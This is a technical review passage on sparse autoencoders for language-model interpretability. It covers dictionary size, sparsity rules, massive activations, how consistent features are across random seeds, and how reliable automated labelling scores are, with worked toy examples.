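Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the combined SAE represents the same information twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

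Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they classified latents by cosine similarity. A latent counted as novel if its highest similarity to any direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. This rule is approximate, but in GPT-2, latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error and those above it tended to increase it.

Of the 1,536 latents in a GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active (3.29) than elsewhere (2.70), while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Averages over all 657 latents showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the smaller SAE was missing information.

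When Leask and colleagues inserted reconstruction latents into the smaller SAE, they removed the similar latents already there. They went from 768 to 12,288 latents this way, doubling the size at each stage. Adding novel latents increased the average number of active latents, while swapping in reconstruction latents reduced it. Both steps lowered the error on average.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as the conjunction latent in the toy network resembles both $a$ and $b$. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape if two are active at once. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active, so the sparsity penalty favours them if the dictionary is large enough.

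Their second method tests whether such latents can be broken into parts. They trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

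Leask and colleagues then gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and had it choose the matching latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the parts with the closest directions from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

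This is good evidence that latents in a large dictionary are often combinations of simpler ones. It is weaker evidence that the parts are more fundamental, because the meta-SAE has its own size and sparsity and explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they found neither a basic set of features nor a rule for choosing the dictionary size. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

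### Sparsity rules

The original penalty on the sum of coefficients, often called the L1 penalty, also makes active coefficients too small. To rebuild a single direction of strength $s$, an SAE chooses the coefficient $z$ that minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets a coefficient of 0.9.

TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the $k$ largest coefficients for each input and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number of latents used can vary between inputs. After training, it replaces the batch limit with a fixed threshold estimated from the training data.

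JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. They leave values above the threshold unchanged and set the others to zero. The training loss adds a penalty for each active latent, and training uses an approximate gradient for this penalty. The analyst can't set the number of active latents directly and may have to train several SAEs to get the number she wants.

Matryoshka SAEs add a constraint on the dictionary's structure. They contain a series of nested dictionaries, each made up of the first latents of the next larger one, and each is trained to reconstruct the activations by itself.

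| Rule | Inputs or features it suits | Effect in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Few features per input, with small total strength | Favours the conjunction |
| TopK | About the same number of features in every input | Needs the conjunction at $k=1$; has no preference at $k=2$ |
| BatchTopK | A varying number of features with a known average | Has no preference at an average of 1; needs the conjunction at 0.75 |
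| JumpReLU | Features that are clearly either present or absent | Favours the conjunction |
| Matryoshka | Broad features that narrower ones refine | Can keep $a$ and $b$ active on $(1,1)$ |

TopK and BatchTopK differ because, without a latent for the conjunction, the four inputs need 0, 1, 1 and 2 active latents. The average is 1 per input, which BatchTopK allows if each batch contains the four inputs equally often. A TopK SAE with $k=1$ can't use two latents on $(1,1)$, so without the conjunction latent it leaves a squared error of 1 there.

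For the Matryoshka case, suppose the first two latents are $a$ and $b$, which must also reconstruct the data without the third. If both were inactive on $(1,1)$, the small dictionary would have a squared error of 2 on a quarter of inputs, or 0.5 on average. Using the conjunction instead would lower the average L1 penalty by only 0.03 at $\lambda = 0.2$, so keeping $a$ and $b$ active gives a lower total loss.

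A rule can reconstruct activations more accurately without being the best for every purpose. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that BatchTopK reconstructs activations more accurately than TopK. But when researchers compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, measuring how much each reconstruction harmed the model's predictions, the results were mixed.

### Shapes that each design can recover

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that each SAE design suits concepts arranged in a particular way in activation space and can entirely miss concepts arranged differently. SAEs that use ReLU (the function $\sigma$ above) or JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions.

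For example, suppose a network represents cold, warm and hot as 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A latent with a threshold of 2.5 is active only for hot. No single threshold can select warm alone, since any latent active for warm must also be active for either hot or cold. A TopK SAE without bias terms activates the same latents for all three, because multiplying the activation by 2 or 3 multiplies every latent's score by the same amount.

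The shared number of dimensions matters because TopK allows every input the same number of active features, $k$. If one concept lies on a line and another fills a three-dimensional space, a $k$ that suits the first is too small for the second.

Curved sets, such as the circle on which some language models place the days of the week, cause a further problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways a dictionary can capture such a shape. A fixed group of directions can span the space that contains it, or individual entries can mark positions along it.

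Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances on a circle of radius 1. One spanning group is up, down, left and right, which takes four directions instead of two because coefficients can't be negative. This group reconstructs every day exactly, with an average coefficient sum of 1.27 and an average of 1.86 active latents. Seven landmark directions, one per day, need a coefficient sum of only 1 and one active latent. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the landmarks if the dictionary has enough latents for them.

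An analyst who inspects latents one at a time could miss the circle in both cases. The landmarks look like seven separate features, and each latent in the spanning group is active on three or four days, which may look like an arbitrary mixture. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work that examined a group of GPT-2 latents together and found that their combined reconstructions of the weekday names formed a cycle.

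Other designs change the unit. Lamsiyah and colleagues list SAEs whose units are multidimensional subspaces and SAEs whose coefficients can be negative. With negative coefficients, the circle needs only two directions instead of four. They add that a fair comparison must account for the units' size, since a two-dimensional unit can carry more information than a single direction.

### Tests with known features

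Nobody has a list of the correct features of a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 activations, each by adding three directions from a set of 4,096 random ones in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents could recover nearly all the directions.

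Chen and colleagues got a much less favourable result for TopK when the number of features varied between activations. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this test used 128 known features and an alignment threshold of 0.9 to count a feature as recovered. TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with 20 active latents but only 23.4 per cent with 50.

One possible explanation is that a budget of 50 gives many inputs more latents than they need. In the toy network, the training objective of a TopK SAE with $k=2$ doesn't favor one perfect dictionary over another, and the same could happen here on a larger scale. But the two tests also differ in their number of features, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of varying sparsity.

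Chen and colleagues propose a different rule, group bias adaptation, which controls how often each latent is active across the dataset. Every latent has a bias, a constant added to its score. Training lowers the bias of latents that are active too often and raises it for those active too rarely. Different groups of latents have different target frequencies. The researchers chose this design because a latent reliably learns a single feature when its own frequency matches the feature's. They call this pattern neuron resonance in the 2026 version of the paper.

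The new rule also assumes that its target frequencies cover the features' true frequencies. In the varying-sparsity test, it recovered 100 per cent of the features when this held and 3.9 per cent when it didn't. In the test with 4,096 directions, each direction occurred in about 0.07 per cent of activations, within the chosen range of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. An analyst studying a language model doesn't know the true frequencies, so can't check the range this way.

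Chen and colleagues also prove that the features are identifiable if each activation combines a small number of features with non-negative coefficients, any two features rarely occur together, and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Any other dictionary that meets these conditions contains essentially the same features, although it may split one of them into several.

The toy network doesn't meet these conditions with either dictionary. In the two-direction dictionary, $b$ is present on half of the inputs where $a$ is present, so the features occur together too often. In the three-direction dictionary, the conjunction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both $a$ and $b$, so the directions are far from perpendicular. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either dictionary.

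*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about standard SAEs. In its mathematical model, they generally shrink the true features or lose them entirely unless those features are extremely sparse. Both analyses use idealised data, so they explain how recovery can fail but not how often it fails in a real language model.

### Very large activations

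In some transformers, early layers write a few activation values at certain tokens that are far larger than the rest. These massive activations help attract attention to those tokens in later layers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how massive activations affect SAEs for ten language models. In the middle layers, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along the first principal component.

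This makes the usual reconstruction score misleading. If the main direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share $U$ is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{main}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}} .$$

The SAEs reconstructed the main direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{rest}}$ was close to $U_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

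The large direction also affects which latents a TopK SAE learns. Take an activation $(t, 0)$, where $t$ is very large. The direction $(1,0)$ can rebuild it with a coefficient of $t$. The directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ can also rebuild it together, each with a coefficient of $t/\sqrt2$, because their second entries cancel. If $k$ is at least 2, the TopK loss is the same for both solutions, whereas an L1 penalty is lower for the first because its coefficients sum to $t$ instead of $1.41t$.

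Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs built the main direction out of 38 to 106 partly aligned latents, which they call tiles. The tiles made up about 1 per cent of the latents in use but often ranked among the most important when the researchers removed latents one at a time and measured the damage to the model's predictions. In the example above, removing one of the two directions leaves $(t/2, t/2)$ or $(t/2, -t/2)$, which adds a large error in the second entry. Such errors can make a latent look important even if it represents no meaningful concept.

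To test this explanation, they removed only the part of each important latent that lay outside the main direction. In four models, this reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage from removing the whole latent, so the damage came mostly from broken cancellation.

Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 made the 50 most important latents far more consistent between seeds. The share of these latents with a close match in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while the number of active latents and the error outside the main direction changed by less than 1 per cent. SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty also had consistent top latents in every model tested, but TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs lacked them where the main direction was dominant.

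With the penalty, though, the number of partly aligned latents on GPT-2 rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73 per cent of the top 50, so the penalty didn't simply replace the tiles with one aligned latent. The preference for smaller coefficients explains why the solution became more consistent, but the two-direction example doesn't explain the solution's final form.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on features aligned with the main direction. Subtracting the direction freed these latents for other information and reduced the error outside the main direction by 33.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent for the other models tested.

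The problem is much smaller in some public dictionaries because of how their developers prepared the activations. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the typical unexplained share outside the main direction was 1.02 to 1.05 times the total unexplained share. The ratio for Qwen Scope was 98.8, but this figure includes extreme activations that its developers had excluded from training. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8 per cent of activations to approximate the developers' filter, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

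## Repeated training: what changes when only the random seed differs

The random seed determines the weights from which SAE training starts. An analyst can justify her dictionary size or sparsity rule, but she has no reason to prefer seed 42 to seed 43. If two runs that differ only in the seed produce different dictionaries, some of the reported features depend on the arbitrary choice of seed.

### Matching two dictionaries

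The latents of an SAE have no fixed order. Shuffling them together with their directions leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so latent 5 in one run need not correspond to latent 5 in another. Researchers therefore pair latents by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions,

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert} .$$

The simplest rule pairs each latent in one dictionary with the most similar direction in the other. It counts the latent as recurring if the similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The average of these best similarities over all $n$ latents is the mean maximum cosine similarity,

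$$\text{MMCS} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j) .$$

Under this rule several latents can have the same partner. One-to-one assignment rules this out by choosing the permutation $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use such an assignment to define the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient,

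$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac1n \max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^n \left|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\right| .$$

The absolute value means that opposite directions count as a perfect match, even though an SAE with non-negative coefficients can't use one in place of the other.

For example, suppose one run learns the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and another learns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

| | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
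| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Best match pairs both rows with $(1,0)$, so both latents pass the threshold and the MMCS is 0.9. One-to-one assignment uses the higher of the two possible totals, $1 + 0.6$ and $0 + 0.8$, so the PW-MCC is 0.8 and only one of the two latents passes. Best match from the columns to the rows gives an MMCS of 0.8 instead of 0.9, so the MMCS depends on which dictionary comes first.

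The average similarity also doesn't determine what share of latents recur. If every pair has a similarity of 0.69, no latent passes the threshold. If 69 per cent of pairs match perfectly and the rest are perpendicular, the average is still 0.69, but 69 per cent of latents pass.

Some similarity arises by chance, because a large dictionary contains many candidates. Among $n$ random directions in $m$ dimensions, the expected similarity between a given direction and its best match is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln n / m}$. With 16,384 latents and 768 dimensions, this limit is 0.16, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be an accident.

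### How many latents recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They matched latents between SAEs twice, once using the dictionary directions and once using the encoder weights, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

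By this definition, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward block of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. Most pairs of latents were either clearly similar or clearly unrelated.

Training with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some latents would remain unmatched even with more seeds.

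Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single SAE probably misses some interpretable latents that training with another seed would have produced.

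In these experiments, overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as the TopK limit $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local minima. They suspect that TopK makes this worse because its output jumps when one latent replaces another among the top $k$.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

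With two runs, an analyst can't tell a latent that nearly always recurs from one that recurred by luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated how often each of its latents reappears in the other 95:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf 1\left[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\right] .$$

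The average was about 0.75. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. In their tables, 45 or 52 per cent of the latents in this type of SAE are stable, and 8 or 10 per cent are unstable.

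They then tested how much each group matters by setting latents to zero. Unstable latents are active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction much more than removing the unstable ones, which barely changed it. The result was similar when they inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2 and measured its next-token predictions.

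The lower frequency of unstable latents doesn't explain their smaller effect, because four times 0.18 is more than 0.44. But the test averages over ordinary text, so it can miss latents that matter on only a few inputs, as a reconstruction score can.

Stable and unstable latents also differed in the descriptions a language model wrote for them. The researchers compared descriptions that predicted activity reasonably well. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent for unstable latents and 32.0 per cent for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 new descriptions into the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy, without seeing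 any activations.

### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent that fails to recur may still describe something that every run captures in another way. Suppose some activations lie in a plane and are spread evenly in all directions. An SAE can describe them with a horizontal and a vertical axis, plus the opposite of each because coefficients can't be negative. It can equally well use axes rotated by any angle $\theta$,

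$$u = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad v = (-\sin\theta, \cos\theta), \qquad h = (h \cdot u)\,u + (h \cdot v)\,v .$$

The last equation holds for every $h$ in the plane, so reconstruction is perfect at every angle. Because the data are evenly spread, no angle gives a sparser description than another, so the seed determines which one training finds. If two dictionaries' axes differ by 45 degrees, each axis has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with its closest match in the other dictionary, even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

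These axes would just pass the 0.7 threshold, but axes can disagree more in higher dimensions. A direction at the same angle to all $r$ axes has a cosine of $1/\sqrt r$ with each, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.32 in ten.

The toy network's activations are unevenly spread, so they don't have this ambiguity. Its four inputs activate an average of 1 latent each with the original axes and 1.25 with axes rotated by 45 degrees, so a penalty on active latents favours the original axes.

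Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2's unstable latents behave partly like the rotated axes. The unstable latents' directions were spread over fewer dimensions than those of an equal number of stable latents. Their effective rank, which measures this spread, was 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, against about 80 per cent for stable latents. The main subspace of one run's unstable directions also captured other runs' unstable directions almost as well as those runs' own subspaces did.

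This agreement is more informative for small subspaces than for large ones, because a random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture, on average, 60 per cent of any direction's squared length. However, a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about equally well on another, which also suggests that unstable directions occupy a similar region in both runs.

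To test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. Eighty of these pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed. The directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace the SAEs learned for them was similar between runs. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

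They also built a more stable dictionary from the repeated runs. They pooled directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its directions became less reproducible during the extra training, so unstable directions may help with reconstruction.

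### Why the reported figures differ

The average reappearance of 0.75 and the overlap of 30 per cent are both shares of latents with a match in another run, because averaging $\hat p_i$ over latents gives the same result as averaging the matched share over runs. They need not contradict each other, since they come from different models, dictionaries and matching rules.

| Study | Model and location | Latents | Measure | Result |
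|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward block | about 131,000 | Same partner by direction and encoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feedforward block | 32,768 | As above | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Best direction cosine at least 0.7 | about 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | PW-MCC, an average cosine | 0.82 |

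The choice between best match and one-to-one assignment probably explains little of the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one assignment, the set of matched latents hardly changed, with an intersection over union of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. Requiring the encoder weights to agree is stricter and may matter more, but neither study isolates its effect. The PW-MCC of 0.82 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that recurred.

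The studies disagree more seriously about which sparsity rule gives more stable latents. At a similar number of active latents, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 0.3 per cent of latents as unstable with an L1 penalty and 9.8 per cent with TopK, although the L1 version explained less of the variance (83 per cent against 89). Song and colleagues found TopK more stable on Pythia, with a PW-MCC of 0.82 against 0.47 for the L1 version.

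Inactive latents may explain part of this. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many latents that were rarely or never active, and these lower an average over the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that brings inactive latents back into use. The two studies also used different versions of the L1 penalty, and Song and colleagues reported the setting with the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE. Showing that one rule is generally more reproducible than the other would require a comparison that controls for these differences.

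### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

Analysts often stop training when the reconstruction error stops falling, which may be too early for the directions to agree across seeds. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, ICML 2026) reports on SAEs for a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). At that stage, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73.

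Liu calculated the random baseline from the distribution of the largest cosine among random directions. The final MMCS was 2.44 times this baseline, so the baseline must be about 0.30. With enough training, agreement in Pythia 410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline for every dictionary size tested. These ratios aren't comparable between the two models. Even identical dictionaries would score only about 3.3 times the baseline in the arithmetic model, and a model with more dimensions usually has a lower baseline, which allows higher ratios.

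Longer training doesn't necessarily remove all disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off near 8 per cent.

Agreement between runs can also be an artefact of the training procedure. In Liu's experiment, restarting inactive latents raised the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of runs without restarts. *Aligned Training* (2026) argues that archetypal SAEs, which were designed to make dictionaries more stable, appeared stable only because the runs shared their initialisation. A test of reproducibility therefore needs independent starting weights for each run.

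### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Later work can build on a shared SAE and its descriptions less easily if the features depend on one seed. Agreement can also help researchers choose settings such as $k$, which they can't choose by reconstruction alone because raising $k$ tends to improve it. In a synthetic test where each activation contained eight features, SAEs recovered the true directions best at $k = 8$.

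Their theoretical argument starts from the spark condition. A dictionary $D$ meets it at sparsity $k$ if two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries never produce the same activation:

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' .$$

This is equivalent to requiring that every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). For $k$ smaller than the number of latents $n$, it states that a suitable set of

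$$k \binom{n}{k}^2$$

sparse codes is enough to determine the dictionary. Any two dictionaries that meet the spark condition and produce the same activations from $k$-sparse codes must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions.

A dictionary of two directions in the plane shows why sparsity matters. If $k = 2$, it can use both directions on every input, so any rotated pair can also reconstruct the data. If $k = 1$ and the data contain several points along each of two axes, a single latent must reconstruct each point, which is possible only if the two directions lie along those axes.

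A TopK SAE meets the theorem's requirements if it reconstructs the necessary activations without error and its encoder recovers every $k$-sparse code $z$ from $Dz$. The recovery condition implies the spark condition because the encoder returns only one code per activation, so different $k$-sparse codes must produce different activations.

Real SAEs don't fully meet these conditions. They leave some reconstruction error, and nobody can check whether the data contain the required set of codes. For 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, the formula gives about $10^{133}$ codes, although a smaller set might be enough. The twenty directions in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial plane also break the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on language models as evidence of approximate consistency and don't claim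 that the theorem guarantees it.

Their own experiments show that disagreement doesn't always mean poor recovery. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the SAEs had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to one another. Several latents matched the same feature well, and different runs favoured different ones. On Pythia, agreement depended strongly on frequency. The average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent, so a high overall score can hide instability among rare features.

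### One useful decomposition among several

Paulo and Belrose take the disagreement between seeds as evidence that an SAE doesn't find the one true list of features. They regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space into categories that can be divided further. This fits the conclusion of *Projecting Assumptions* that no single SAE design suits every kind of concept. *PhysSAE* (2026) takes the same view of networks that solve physics equations. Its dictionaries from different seeds had an average matched similarity of about 0.35, and the paper describes them as different but equally valid decompositions.

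Song and colleagues reply that even a decomposition valued only for its usefulness is more useful if it is stable, and that explanations built from features that change between runs are hard to verify. The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different claims. An analyst who saves one SAE and uses a latent as a detector can test that detector directly, even if another seed would not have produced it. If she claims that the latent is a basic unit of the model, its failure to recur is evidence against her claim. If only the subspace recurs, the evidence supports a claim about the subspace better than a claim about any one direction in it.

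High agreement between runs doesn't show that there is a single true list of features, because runs that differ only in the seed share the same data, dictionary size and sparsity rule, and can all inherit the same bias. For example, if $a = b$ on every training input, the sparsity penalty favours a merged latent, which could recur in every run with a cosine similarity of 1.

Recurrence also doesn't show that a label is right. A labeller who saw only this corpus could call the merged latent "French" in every run, although it responds just as strongly to questions. Song and colleagues found that latents with similar directions usually received similar descriptions. The average similarity rating was 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant. But the same labelling method can make the same mistake twice, so two descriptions can agree and both be wrong.

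## Labelling: how units get their descriptions and scores

Large dictionaries contain millions of latents, so researchers usually rely on automated labelling, in which language models write and score the descriptions. Researchers often treat the score as a measure of how interpretable a latent is, and average scores to compare whole SAEs.

### From examples to a score

The analyst runs a corpus through the network and collects passages on which the latent is active, often the ten with the highest activation. She gives these to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description such as "algebraic equations". Another model, the scorer, receives the description and new passages and predicts how the latent responds to them. The score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

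The choice of examples given to an explainer affects its description of a latent, according to earlier findings reviewed in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026). An explainer given only the strongest examples writes concise, specific descriptions that miss part of the latent's range. Random examples cover more contexts, while examples from every level of activation can make the description too broad.

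Researchers use several scores, and four are common.

| Score | What the scorer does | How the analyst calculates the score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the latent is active, from 0 to 10 | Correlation between predicted and actual activation (chance is 0) |
| Detection | Decides which passages fit the description | AUROC for separating active from inactive passages (chance is 0.5) |
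| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked words in a passage fit the description | AUROC for separating correctly from wrongly marked words (chance is 0.5) |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | Average precision when the passages are ranked by activation |

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test whether the description predicts activation. Purity tests the reverse, whether a high activation means that the concept is present.

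### A wrong label with a perfect score

The toy network's three-direction dictionary has a separate latent for the conjunction of $a$ and $b$, so its latent for $a$ is active only on $(1,0)$, a French statement. An explainer given only French statements could easily label this latent "French".

The score reveals the mistake only if the inactive examples include $(1,1)$. If the analyst draws them from inputs without $a$, which are $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the label "French" predicts every one correctly. If she uses all three inactive inputs, the label wrongly predicts activity on $(1,1)$, one error in three.

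Detection answers are yes or no, so the AUROC is the average of the share of active examples that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive examples that it rejects. With all three inactive inputs, the AUROC is $\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac23\right) \approx 0.83$. For simulation, the predicted activations on $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the actual ones are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their correlation is $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$.

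| Inactive examples | "French": detection | "French": simulation | "French statement": both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ | 0.83 | 0.58 | 1 |

With the easier examples, the wrong label and the right one get the same score. This can easily happen because analysts often choose inactive passages at random. If French questions make up 0.5 per cent of the inactive passages, a random sample of ten will include none about 95 per cent of the time ($0.995^{10} \approx 0.95$). To find such errors, analysts have to look for passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

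### How stable the scores are

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a latent keeps its score when the analyst changes an apparently minor part of this procedure. They used SAEs for Pythia 160M and for Apertus 8B, a larger multilingual model, and scored about 250 latents in most experiments. They varied one choice at a time:

- The corpus was the Pile, Wikipedia, computer code or C4, a collection of web text.
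- The examples were five random draws of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, both small commercial models.
- The wording was the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC),

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

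where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of scores between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same latent's score when the pipeline changes. By convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor. Suppose that changing the examples moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.1. If the latents themselves differ by a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$. If they differ by only 0.05, it is $0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2$. A low ICC can therefore come from noisy scores or from latents that hardly differ.

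In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

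Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.82 across paraphrases but 0.18 across draws, so the wording matters much less than the passages. Fuzzing has a poor ICC in every row, even when only the wording changes. The paraphrase results may be slightly too favourable because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia instead, simulation and detection stayed above 0.79, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

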